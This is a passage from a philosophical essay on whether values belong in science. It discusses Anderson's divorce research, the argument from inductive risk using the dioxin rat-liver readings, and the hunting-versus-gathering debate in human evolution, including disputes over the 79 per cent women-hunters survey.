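Anderson thinks people fear values in science mainly because they assume that evidence can't count for or against a value. She finds this assumption inconsistent with another common worry, that feminists will ignore inconvenient facts. If facts couldn't count against feminist values, she argues, no fact would be inconvenient. Her argument is clever but not quite decisive, since a fact can also be inconvenient because it shows that a favourite policy won't work, without counting against the value behind that policy.

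She has a better argument from emotional experience. Diane goes into politics expecting to love it, but the backbiting depresses her and even her victories feel hollow. Her misery can be evidence about the value of a political career for her because it represents that life as bad, doesn't simply reflect what she already believed, and can be mistaken. For example, her friend Sharon might persuade her that a victory that felt hollow had changed the terms of debate. If Diane ignored her feelings and carried on, she would be holding her original values dogmatically.

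Anderson finds something similar in Stewart's interviews. Some mothers had believed that parents should keep firm authority over their children for its own sake. After divorcing, they began to consult their children more. The children did no worse, and the mothers did better. Those results show that firm authority had drawbacks. Anderson also takes one mother's experience as evidence that it was no longer worth having for its own sake in her family. The mother found that the old arrangement no longer made sense without a husband to share decisions with.

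Mills doubts that emotions are reliable enough for this. Millions of men with rich emotional lives held sexist beliefs for centuries, and their feelings mostly failed to alert them to the injustice. In *Getting to the Point* (2006), the philosopher Sharyn Clough would leave emotions out of the argument. She says people learn from experience what to call "good" or "sexist", much as they learn which things conduct electricity, so they can test value judgements directly. But two people can agree about which families are traditional and still disagree about whether living that way is good. In *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values* (2020), Clough answers the worry that testing values weakens their authority. She thinks people should keep all their beliefs, moral or factual, open to correction.

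Anderson is surely right that people revise their values after experience, often wisely. But Diane's misery counts against her career only if her happiness matters, so she is using one value to correct another. Scientists also rely on some beliefs when they test others, so this isn't a special defect of ethics. This reliance does limit how far evidence can settle disagreements between people who share few values. A strict traditionalist could listen to the same mothers and conclude that they had found their duty too hard.

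### Whether the values ever did any supporting

Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept nearly everything that Stewart's team did. They already allow values to influence the choice of topic, and Brown notes in *For Values in Science* that many also allow values to influence how scientists frame hypotheses. On this view, feminist values led the team to ask certain questions and record certain outcomes, but the team based its conclusions on ordinary evidence.

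Anderson accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that scientists should judge a theory only by the evidence and by epistemic values. She also insists on distinguishing between guiding research and showing which answers are true. She argues instead against the claim that sound theories neither presuppose nor support any moral or political judgement. So her case study doesn't refute the value-free ideal as its defenders usually state it.

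Anderson has a stronger reply when the conclusion is about what is good for people. The 70 per cent figure supports the claim that divorce benefited many women only if a woman's own opinion of her life is a good guide to how well it is going. Anderson thinks it is a good but fallible guide, and that Stewart's team therefore learned more by asking women for their opinions. Someone who thinks a good life consists in doing one's duty could accept the figure but deny that it shows any benefit.

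As with the poverty line, a defender could put this value judgement into the definition of "benefit" and leave the rest to science. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, considers this response but argues from a case in conservation biology that choosing the definition is sometimes part of the science. He is partly answering Douglas, who wrote that "values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so", and he replies that a careful ethical argument is much more disciplined than a wish. That seems right, and such an argument could help to show that financial independence is part of a good life, though not how many of the women had gained any. Mills doubts that feminist values can help even to choose definitions in geology or solid geometry.

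## Dioxin, rat livers and how much evidence is enough

Defenders of the value-free ideal can let a researcher's values affect her questions and definitions, as long as they don't affect her judgement of whether the evidence supports her conclusion. The argument from inductive risk is about that judgement. Evidence never completely proves a scientific claim, so anyone who accepts one may be wrong, and the mistake may harm other people. A scientist may therefore be unable to decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad a mistake would be.

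In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) illustrated the argument with research on dioxin. Dioxins are toxic chemicals that form when people burn waste, bleach paper pulp with chlorine or make certain weedkillers. "Dioxin" usually means the most toxic one, TCDD.

### Three readings of the same slides

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin. For two years they fed rats 1, 10 or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight a day, while a control group got none. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, gives the concentrations in the feed as 22, 210 and 2,200 parts per trillion. The toxicologists then examined slides of the rats' organs for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results from the females' livers.

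Pathologists later reread the same liver slides twice, but nobody repeated the experiment. Robert Squire read them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 a private contractor, PATHCO, assembled seven pathologists to read them again at the paper industry's request. The table gives the number of female rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, according to each reading.

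| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | Dow, 1978 | Squire for EPA, 1980 | Paper industry's panel, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |

These figures come from a 2003 draft EPA chapter, *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals*. Douglas gives Dow's count at 10 nanograms as 20 rather than 18, apparently by adding two rats with malignant tumours to eighteen with benign ones. Some rats may have had both, however.

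At 10 nanograms, Squire found tumours in three times as many rats as the panel did. The panel used newer criteria, which pathologists had drawn up in the 1980s to make such diagnoses clearer, but its seven members still often disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine then weakened its water-quality standards based on the panel's reading, according to Douglas in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. According to a National Academies timeline, a scientific group at EPA also recommended moderating the agency's estimate of the cancer risk, but the agency's Science Advisory Board found no new data to support a change.

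The evidence that the pathologists saw what their clients wanted them to see is weak. Because the panel used different criteria, nobody can tell from the counts how much of the difference came from the criteria and how much, if any, came from the funding. Dow had its own reasons to hope that dioxin was safe, yet its toxicologists reported twice as many tumours at 10 nanograms as the panel did. Panels like this are also fairly ordinary. The National Toxicology Program, a US government body, had a working group of pathologists evaluate the slides from a later study of its own. Douglas doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and her argument would apply even if everyone who read the slides had been scrupulous.

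In all three readings, tumours were significantly more common at 10 and 100 nanograms than among the controls, but not at 1. The relative increase at 10 nanograms was larger in the panel's reading, at nearly eight times the control rate, compared with about three times in the others. But the absolute increase matters more for estimating how many extra cancers a dose causes, and it was 16 percentage points in the panel's reading, 26 in Dow's and 35 in Squire's.

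Later research has supported the finding that dioxin causes cancer in animals. By 2003 EPA had reported that every long-term animal study was positive, including studies of mice and hamsters. IARC has classed TCDD as a human carcinogen since 1997, and kept it in that class after reviewing newer evidence in *Chemical Agents and Related Occupations* (2012). The size of the risk at low doses has been much harder to establish. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006) criticised EPA for emphasising the positive findings in human studies without fully discussing whether the studies agreed.

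### The argument and its arithmetic

Churchman made an early version of the argument in 1948, and Rudner gave the classic one in 1953. Rudner was dissatisfied with the usual objections to value-free science, such as that scientists choose topics they care about or that they are only human. He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements to do science. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He wrote that this decision depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Dressel, *Inductive risk*).

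In his most dramatic example, the Manhattan Project physicists had to accept that an atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they could test one. They presumably wanted much better evidence for this than a manufacturer wants before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Douglas gives more familiar examples. Emergency doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one would be terrible, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

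The argument is easier to assess with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a toxicologist has to accept or reject the claim that a chemical is harmful, and that, given her evidence, the probability that it is harmful is *p*. Let F be the cost of a false alarm (accepting the claim when the chemical is harmless) and M the cost of a miss (rejecting it when the chemical is harmful). Correct answers cost nothing. If she accepts the claim, her expected cost is (1 − *p*)F, and if she rejects it, her expected cost is *p*M. Accepting is therefore better when

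(1 − *p*)F < *p*M, or equivalently *p* > F / (F + M).

Suppose *p* is 0.2. If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and she should accept the claim. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she should reject the claim on the same evidence. Dressel derives a more general formula that also counts the benefits of being right. In that formula, F is the difference in value between rejecting a false claim and accepting it, and M is the difference between accepting a true claim and rejecting it.

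This threshold is easy to confuse with the 5 per cent level of statistical significance, which limits how often a test will give a false alarm when the chemical does nothing. That isn't the same as the probability that the chemical is harmful. Still, choosing a significance level involves a similar trade-off. If toxicologists relax it, they miss fewer real harms but raise more false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, they need a better experiment, usually with more animals. Douglas cites a 1996 estimate that a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

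### Reporting probabilities

Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. The toxicologist should report that the probability of harm is 0.2 and let other people apply their own thresholds. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor injecting children needs more assurance than a researcher injecting mice, so no single verdict would suit both, but both can use the same probability.

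Rudner had already considered this idea and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.2, and could be wrong about that too. If she reports how sure she is of the 0.2, she could be wrong about that as well. Douglas makes the same objection, and thinks that pushing the value judgement back a step only makes it harder to see.

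This regress is probably the weaker part of the case against Jeffrey. Someone can be 20 per cent confident that it will rain without accepting any theory about her own confidence. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, add that a well-run study limits this uncertainty fairly precisely, so the regress soon stops mattering. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey by proposing that scientists use a Bayesian model of belief, in which beliefs come in degrees. She also sees a tension between scientific ethics and letting values into these judgements.

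The practical objections are more serious. Epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how unreliable, so it would be unreasonable to expect the final probability to include a precise estimate of that error. At the AAP conference (2026), a meeting of Australasian philosophers, speakers argued that reporting probabilities wouldn't give Jeffrey the division of labour he wanted anyway. Scientists who advise governments also help to decide which policies and outcomes are worth considering, as they do in the United Nations' climate reports.

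Pettigrew (2021) raises a different difficulty in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*. He argues that the same evidence often permits a wide range of rational probabilities, depending on a person's attitude to epistemic risk, which is roughly the risk of having inaccurate beliefs. Two careful toxicologists might then report probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 from the same data. But an attitude to inaccuracy isn't a view about public health, so this difference doesn't by itself bring in non-epistemic values.

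### Slides on the borderline

Jeffrey's proposal has most trouble with slides that pathologists can't confidently classify. To compute the probability that dioxin causes cancer, a statistician needs to know how many rats had tumours, so somebody has to classify the slides first.

Suppose that in a study with 50 dosed rats and 50 controls, 6 of the dosed rats have clear tumours and 8 have borderline growths, while 2 of the controls have clear tumours and 1 has a borderline growth. If the pathologist doesn't count the borderline growths, the totals are 6 and 2, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 13 per cent of the time if the chemical did nothing. If she does count them, the totals are 14 and 3, and chance would produce a gap at least as large as this one less than 1 per cent of the time.

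Hiding which rats got the chemical from the pathologist might help. If she leaned the same way on every slide, and borderline growths were equally common in both groups, her leaning would mostly cancel out in a comparison between them. It wouldn't have in Kociba's study, where the panel's share of rats with tumours was 16 percentage points lower than Squire's among the controls but 36 points lower at 10 nanograms. Nobody could have hidden the doses completely either, because the livers at the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise.

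A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologist to give a probability for each slide, or to report the borderline growths separately. This would be an improvement, and EPA did something similar when it printed the three readings side by side. But the pathologists disagreed partly about what to call a tumour, and "a 60 per cent chance of a tumour" doesn't mean much until they agree on that. A study also involves many other choices, such as which data to discard as unreliable. If researchers reported a result for every combination of just twenty yes-or-no choices, they would have to publish more than a million versions.

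So scientists have to make some of these choices before anyone can report a probability, but that doesn't mean they have to make them on ethical grounds. The pathologist could follow a manual, take a vote or toss a coin. Douglas therefore relies on a further premise, that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the harm their mistakes might do.

### Believing and acting

Another reply follows from the arithmetic. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.05 and the toxicologist puts the probability of harm at 0.2, she accepts that the chemical is harmful although she thinks it is four times as likely to be harmless. It would be bizarre for her to believe that the chemical is harmful, but a 0.2 probability of harm could be a very good reason to keep it out of drinking water.

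In the early 1960s, Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for some purpose, and he thought Rudner had treated these as the same thing. Uygun Tunç and Tunç agree, and point out that engineers constantly use Newton's mechanics although they know it isn't strictly true. In their view, a scientist has to report her methods and doubts honestly, but a government that acts on the report is responsible for weighing the consequences.

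Douglas answers that people treat scientists as authorities, so what a scientist asserts has foreseeable effects. A scientist who tells a regulator that a chemical is safe knows roughly what will happen next. We would blame a guide who told skaters the ice was safe without considering what would happen if he was wrong, even though he only spoke. Douglas holds scientists responsible for considering the consequences of error only in research whose errors could affect people outside the field. She exempts work on the coherence of atom beams, for example, though she thinks such research is becoming a minority of science.

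Levi seems to be right about belief, and Douglas about advice. The costs of regulation have no bearing on whether dioxin causes tumours, so they shouldn't change how confident a toxicologist is that it does. They may well affect what she should tell an agency that wants a quick yes or no, though she can often decline to give such a plain answer.

### Hedging

The philosopher Gregor Betz recommends that scientists hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. A toxicologist could say that between 9 and 27 of the 50 rats had tumours at 10 nanograms, depending on the reading, and that every reading found more tumours at that dose than among the controls. The threshold formula helps explain why this might work. A claim with a probability of 0.999 is worth accepting unless a false alarm would be more than 999 times as bad as a miss, so people with very different values should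 be able to accept the same claims.

But cautious claims tend to be less informative. In *Comment* (2020), a reply to a defender of the value-free ideal, Hicks, Jessey Wright and P.D. Magnus argue that scientific inquiry can't avoid such trade-offs. The trade-off is severe for dioxin at low doses. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin, like most poisons, is harmless below a certain dose. Others assumed that, like radiation, it carries some risk at any dose. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

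Kociba's rat study was too small to settle this. If 1 nanogram a day caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would have, on average, only half an extra case.

Other evidence helped a little. In the panel's reading, 26 of the 27 livers with tumours in the two higher-dose groups also showed signs of poisoning. The poisoning may have caused the tumours, in which case a dose too small to poison the liver would be safe. But EPA noted that male rats on high doses also had damaged livers and didn't develop liver tumours, so the damage can't be the whole explanation. A toxicologist who allowed for both assumptions would probably say something true, but a regulator couldn't use it to choose between limits that differ a hundredfold. Betz could fairly answer that this choice is the regulator's job.

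### Breaking ties

Dressel thinks the argument from inductive risk succeeds only in part. He imagines Rudner's perfect scientist deciding whether to use a model. She gives a weight of *T*, between 0 and 1, to the scientific benefits of her choice, and a weight of 1 − *T* to everything else. She can set *T* at 1 and ignore everything except the scientific benefits, so the argument doesn't show that she *must* use non-epistemic values.

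According to Dressel, a perfect scientist chooses the option that is better for science, but if two options are equally good for science, she should choose the one that is better for people. She could roll a die instead, but then she might harm people for no scientific gain. Dressel thinks such ties are more common than they seem, because scanty evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.4.

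A borderline slide may be such a tie, but a pathologist who breaks every tie in the same direction can change the study's result. In the invented example, eight growths in the dosed rats accounted for most of the difference. Even if each choice is neutral for science on its own, all of them together are not.

### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas accepts that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument. To rule it out while still making room for values, she distinguishes two roles they can play. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for the choice. This is fine when a scientist refuses to do a cruel experiment, but not when the scientist is deciding what to believe. In an indirect role, a value affects only how much evidence the scientist demands, because it affects how bad each possible mistake would be.

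Suppose a pathologist is worried that strict limits on dioxin will close paper mills. Her worry plays a direct role if she calls a slide healthy because a tumour would be bad news for the mills. It plays an indirect role if she calls the slide healthy because the signs of a tumour are too faint to justify the risk of closing mills for nothing. She records the same result either way, so it may be impossible to tell from one slide which role her worry played.

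The difference shows when the evidence gets stronger. Two toxicologists whose thresholds for accepting a claim of harm are 0.05 and 0.5 disagree when the probability of harm is 0.2, but both accept the claim at 0.9 and reject it at 0.01. Someone who simply wants the mills to stay open will still reject it at 0.9.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that the distinction works, because it doesn't limit how far values may move the threshold. If a toxicologist thinks that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is 0.001, and she will accept almost any claim that a chemical is harmful. If she thinks the reverse, she will reject nearly all such claims. In practice this is hardly better than wishful thinking. Douglas could impose a limit on epistemic grounds, but they argue that this would return her to the value-free ideal. They are right that Douglas needs some limit, but this last step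 seems too quick, since an epistemic limit might allow a range of thresholds within which values could guide the choice.

They also deny that scientists' existing standards are arbitrary. Fields use different significance levels partly because they differ in their typical sample sizes and in the share of tested hypotheses that are likely to be true. This is why particle physicists can insist on "five sigma" and psychologists can't. Within a field, researchers with opposite politics use the same level so that people can compare and combine their studies. Suppose some researchers, out of concern for women's health, relaxed the level from 5 to 9 per cent when testing whether a drug causes breast cancer. They would get more false alarms, and it would still be hard to justify treating 8.99 per cent differently from 9.01.

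This is a good argument for having shared standards, but shared standards don't remove the trade-off between false alarms and misses. A standard that suits psychologists may lead toxicologists to miss too many poisons. And shared criteria for diagnosing tumours didn't stop the panel's seven pathologists from disagreeing.

### Whose values

If values should sometimes affect these judgements, it matters a great deal whose values they are. A pathologist knows a lot about livers, but this gives her no special authority to weigh cancers against jobs on behalf of people in Maine.

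*A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that scientists are badly placed to assess the social consequences of their work, and that decisions may be skewed if scientists and policy makers both try to allow for them. For example, a pathologist might count every borderline growth as a tumour, to be safe. A regulator who doesn't know this might then add the usual safety margin, and the resulting limit would be stricter than either intended. Douglas thinks scientists can't leave these judgments to others, because the choices come up throughout their work and few outsiders have the expertise to make them.

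Dressel considers two ways to protect the public's right to decide. Scientists can disclose the values they used, which takes little effort, but a reader who disagrees with those values usually can't work out what the study would have found with different ones. Or scientists can consult the people affected before they begin. This gives those people more say, but it is slow, and impractical for the many small technical choices in a study. He suggests combining the two. The public would be closely involved in studies that bear directly on policy and would help write general guidelines for the rest. Scientists would disclose any further judgements they had to make.

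Disclosure could work unusually well for rat livers because pathologists could publish one count that includes the borderline growths and one that excludes them, much as the World Bank lets people choose their own poverty line. A public body could decide in advance which count regulators should use. But the pathologists would still have to decide which growths were borderline.

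## Man the Hunter and the reading of evidence

The pathologists who read the rat slides disagreed about what the slides showed. People can also agree about what an object is but disagree about what it is evidence for. Some anthropologists took the earliest stone tools as evidence that hunting by men had made us human, while others took the same tools as evidence that gathering by women had.

The hunting story goes back at least to Charles Darwin, who thought that upright walking, large brains and tools developed together with hunting. Its best-known modern version comes from "Man the Hunter", a symposium of about 75 anthropologists in Chicago in April 1966, and from the book that followed in 1968. In the book, Sherwood Washburn and C.S. Lancaster traced tool use, cooperation among men and lasting bonds between couples to the hunting of large animals. On this account, men hunted together and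 shared the meat with their families. Another contributor, William Laughlin, called hunting "the master behavior pattern of the human species".

Other contributors disagreed. Richard Lee, one of the organisers, reported that the !Kung of the Kalahari got 60 to 80 per cent of their food by weight from plants that women gathered. According to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, a 2023 review, James Woodburn reported that Hadza men in Tanzania rarely killed large game. Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* that Washburn and Lancaster's chapter was added late and that nobody had discussed it at the meeting. Washburn also chose the title *Man the Hunter*, which several participants thought sexist. Lee, who had been Washburn's student, recalled in 2025 that he hadn't felt able to overrule him.

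The anthropologist Sally Slocum called the hunting story "a theory that leaves out half the human species". In *Woman the Gatherer* (1975), she argued that as infants came to depend on their mothers for longer, mothers had to gather food for their children as well as themselves. She suggested that the first great inventions may therefore have been containers for food and slings for babies. Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman, another of Washburn's students, worked this into a fuller theory in 1976. They thought women developed tools for gathering plants on the savannah, and that food sharing began between mothers and children.

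### One stone and two stories

Suppose an archaeologist finds a sharp, chipped stone about two million years old. Someone who assumes that men made the first stone tools for hunting will see it as evidence that hunting drove human evolution. Someone else may assume that women had long gathered food with sticks and baskets, which have since rotted, and will see the stone as a later gathering tool, useful for cutting up tough plants. The two can still agree on the stone's age, shape and sharpness.

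Which theory the stones support depends on who is assumed to have made them, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that men made them for hunting. The probability of finding many from the period when brains were growing might then be 0.6 if hunting drove human evolution, and 0.2 if gathering did. If women made them for gathering, the probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.6. Someone sure that men made the stones should therefore count them as fairly good evidence for the hunting theory, and someone sure that women did should count them as equally good evidence for the gathering theory. Someone who gives each assumption a probability of 0.5 gets a 0.4 probability of finding the stones under either theory, so the stones don't favor either one.

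According to Venkataraman and colleagues, researchers have since found that the tools' users were butchering animals and processing plants by about 2.6 million years ago. Cut marks on bones leave little doubt that meat was becoming a larger part of the diet. But the marks don't show who used the tools, or whether the people who ate an antelope had killed it or found a lion's leftovers.

Evidence did overturn one assumption behind a cruder hunting story. In the 1950s Raymond Dart interpreted animal bones from South African sites as the weapons of murderous ape-men, an idea the playwright Robert Ardrey made famous. Science for the People's *Re-Examining the Anthropological Records* mentions Ardrey's "room of bones", which he took to show that our earliest ancestors used their first tools as weapons. In 1981 the archaeologist C.K. Brain published evidence that large carnivores had preyed on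 the ape-men at three South African sites.

### Where values can hide

In 1983 the philosopher Helen Longino and the biologist Ruth Doell used the stone tools to explain how evidence works. Longino developed the argument in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), and her *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) gives a short version. Data and hypotheses usually describe different things. The data on the stones cover their age, shape and location, while the hypothesis is about who fed whom and how this changed the species. Logic alone can't connect the two, so a background assumption has to.

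Social values can go unnoticed in such assumptions. In 1960s America, many people took it for granted that men went out to work and women stayed at home, so the idea that men had invented tools and provided the food may have seemed too obvious to need defending. Washburn and Lancaster wrote about soaking, boiling and grinding wild plants but, according to Venkataraman and colleagues, didn't mention that women usually do this work. The gathering theory likewise depended on the assumption that women had made the tools, and Longino applied her argument to it too.

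Longino's argument applies even to a scientist who measures the stones correctly, reasons well and is quite willing to change his mind. He still needs some assumption about who made the tools, and he would need one even if he stopped caring whether men were important. Colleagues can catch a prejudiced scientist who ignores or bends the evidence by checking his work against ordinary standards. But if everyone in a field shares an assumption, they can check one another's work for years without noticing it. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* contrasts Longino's argument with the view that less racist science only needs less racist scientists. Her remedy is criticism from people who don't share the assumption, and she set out conditions that a scientific community must meet for such criticism to work.

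Her argument shows that people need background assumptions to use evidence, but it doesn't show that those assumptions must contain social values. An archaeologist who distinguishes cut marks from tooth marks relies on assumptions about how stone and teeth damage bone, and it is hard to find any politics in them. Whether values have influenced the assumptions has to be shown case by case. The evidence that they did is fairly strong for the hunting theory, since Lee's figures on women's gathering were in the same book.

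### Waiting for more evidence

The philosopher Susan Haack (1993) replied to arguments like this that if the evidence doesn't decide between two theories, scientists should suspend judgement until they have more. She thought the public should be less trusting of scientists who don't. She denied that a gap in the evidence allows anyone to "choose to believe whatever theory suits our political purposes".

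In *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, Intemann (2005) is more sympathetic to feminist values in science but agrees about the logic. She examined several versions of the claim that such values can help justify a theory, and found that none follows from the gap between theory and observation. This seems right, because the person who gave each assumption about the stones a probability of 0.5 has no reason to believe either theory, and wanting one theory to be true doesn't give them a reason.

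One reply is that scientists can't suspend judgement over a gap they haven't noticed. If everyone assumes that men made the stone tools, the tools seem to support the hunting theory directly, and people may not notice the assumption until someone proposes a rival theory. This is a good reason to want scientists with different values, but it explains only how people find a gap, not what they should believe afterwards.

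Some philosophers also point out that researchers have to work with some theory before they have all the evidence, and may choose one partly for its social promise. That seems harmless as long as they don't mistake the choice for a finding.

It is harder to say how far Haack's advice should go. All evidence depends on background assumptions, including those archaeologists use to date a stone, so a scientist who waited for evidence free of them would wait for ever. Haack could sensibly answer that scientists should suspend judgement only when a conclusion depends on an assumption nobody has good grounds for. Much then depends on whether anyone can test the assumption. In 1990 Longino thought nobody could ever get the evidence to decide between the hunting and gathering theories. She may still be right about who held the stones two million years ago, but archaeologists have found better evidence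 for more recent periods.

### A burial in Peru

In 2018 Randall Haas and his team were digging at Wilamaya Patjxa, a site high in the Andes, when they found the remains of someone who had died about 9,000 years ago. A large kit of stone tools for killing big animals and preparing their hides lay beside the bones. *Prehistoric female hunter discovery upends gender role assumptions* (Wei-Haas, 2020) quotes Haas's recollection of what the team thought: "He must have been a really great hunter." Peptides (protein fragments) in the teeth later showed that the hunter was female. She had died between the ages of 17 and 19.

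Haas and his colleagues published the find in 2020, along with a review of other early burials in the Americas that contained big-game hunting tools. The anthropology magazine Sapiens reports that 41 per cent of the 27 skeletons whose sex they could determine were probably female. The team suggested that both men and women had hunted big game. With so few skeletons, the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 25 to 59 per cent, even if the burials were a fair sample.

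A 2023 study of wear on the stone points, *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points*, found damage from both cutting and use as projectiles on the woman's points and on those buried with a man at the same site. So although a sceptic could say the points were knives or grave gifts, they weren't only knives, and nobody had made them just for the grave. According to the study, men might have used the woman's points and then given them to her when she died, but this is unlikely because, in the societies that anthropologists have observed, mourners usually bury people with objects that match the dead person's gender and work.

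That is a background assumption of the kind Longino described. It is reasonable, and archaeologists have often relied on it when the skeleton was male. In *The Myth of Man the Hunter*, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers usually presume that stone points in a man's grave were for hunting but need more persuading when the grave is a woman's. Anyone who doubts the assumption should doubt it for men as well.

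### Seventy-nine per cent

*The Myth of Man the Hunter* is mainly a survey of foraging societies that ethnographers have described over roughly the past century. (Its first author is Abigail Anderson, not Elizabeth Anderson, the philosopher who wrote about divorce research.) The team started with 391 societies and found explicit information about hunting in 63 of them. Women hunted in 50 of those 63, or 79 per cent.

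The survey counted women as hunters if an ethnographer described them going on hunts and tracking, finding or helping to kill animals. Carrying the meat home wasn't enough. The team didn't try to measure how much women killed, because few sources recorded this. Women hunted large animals in 17 of the 45 societies where the team could judge the size of the game.

The result got a lot of press, and fifteen anthropologists soon went back to the sources. In *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) agree that women can and do hunt, but dispute the survey's sample and coding.

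The survey described its societies as coming from D-PLACE, a database of human cultures, but 22 of the 63 weren't in it. Women hunted in 18 of those 22, which the anthropologists take as a sign of bias. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because women also hunted in 32 of the other 41, by the survey's own count. Dropping all 22 would only lower the share of societies where women hunted from 79 to 78 per cent.

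The societies the survey left out are a more serious problem. The anthropologists found 18 that were in D-PLACE and had good descriptions of hunting. For nine, the sources explicitly reported that women didn't hunt, and for the other nine they mentioned only men's hunting. Adding the first nine would lower the survey's figure to 69 per cent, and adding all 18 would lower it to 62. If many more such societies are missing, the survey didn't meet Elizabeth Anderson's requirement that evidence have a fair chance of going the other way.

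Whether to add the second nine depends on how to interpret an ethnographer's silence about women hunting. That silence suggests that women didn't hunt if ethnographers generally noticed what women did, but it suggests much less if they mostly talked to and followed men. Venkataraman and colleagues acknowledge that twentieth-century ethnographers may have had biases, but point out that many of the societies in their comparison had been studied in long fieldwork, some of it specifically on hunting.

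Some of the coding was inconsistent. The survey classed the Jahai of Malaysia as having no women hunters because a source said that women never hunt. An ethnographer had written almost the same about the !Kung, but the survey classed them as having women hunters. It also counted the !Kung twice, under two names. For the Maidu of California, the only evidence of women hunting that the critics found was that people made snares out of women's hair. The critics say the survey's mistakes all push the result in the same direction, but they don't accuse its team of cherry-picking on purpose.

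Venkataraman and colleagues then reread the survey's sources for the 63 societies and recorded how often women hunted. They treated animals of 45 kilograms or more as large game. Their codes give the following totals.

| How often women hunt | Game of any size | Large game |
|---|---|---|
| At least rarely | 44 of 63 (70%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |
| At least sometimes | 35 of 63 (56%) | 9 of 63 (14%) |
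| Frequently | 21 of 63 (33%) | 3 of 63 (5%) |

Even by the lowest standard, the survey's figure falls from 79 to 70 per cent. The critics found no evidence of women hunting in eight of its 50 positive cases, but found some in two of its 13 negative cases. That correction depends mainly on what the sources contain, while the much larger gap between 70 and 5 per cent depends on what someone means by saying that women hunt. Venkataraman and colleagues warn that none of these figures represents foragers in general, because they come from the survey's flawed sample.

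Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Correction*, kept their result but explained their methods more fully. They had counted any killing of birds or land animals with backbones as hunting, even if the ethnographer used a word like "acquire" instead of "hunt". Critics had complained that five of the societies were really farmers. They replied that many anthropologists use "forager" broadly, and that women hunted in four of those five anyway. They also added page numbers for the sources, which makes the coding easier to check.

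Some cases remain unclear however carefully people read the sources. Franz Boas described Inuit women who guarded breathing holes in the ice and scared off the seals, so that the seals had to surface where a man waited with a spear. The women clearly helped catch the seals but didn't kill them.

Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite a 2009 estimate that women hunt in only 13 of 179 foraging societies, or 7 per cent. Nobody has yet replaced this estimate with a count from a large and fair sample, so the best conclusion for now is that women's hunting is fairly widespread but men do most of the hunting, especially of large game.

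### Why count hunting at all

Venkataraman and colleagues also object to judging women's importance by how much they hunt. They think this belittles the gathering, food preparation, child care and toolmaking that foragers depend on. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the old hunting story and some attempts to refute it share the value judgement that hunting is the work that matters most.

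Hunting versus gathering may not be the best way to divide up the work. In their 2026 history, Venkataraman and colleagues follow the archaeologist Robert Kelly, who thinks the real division is between risky and less risky ways of getting food. Among the Batek of Malaysia, women catch about a fifth of the bamboo rats. On Kelly's view, a woman hunting bamboo rats may have more in common with a woman digging up roots than with a man following a large animal that he will probably fail to catch.

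Surveys of recent societies also can't establish who hunted in the distant past. Some of the women in them hunted with guns, and nearly all recent foragers outside Australia have had long dealings with farmers or herders. The archaeologist Sally Binford warned in the 1968 book against treating living foragers as relics of the ice ages. Venkataraman and colleagues think early humans probably divided the work flexibly, with women getting more of the plants and small animals and men more of the large game and honey. But researchers disagree about when this began, with proposals ranging from more than 2.6 million years ago to less than 12,000 years ago.

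## One immigration dataset and seventy-one research teams

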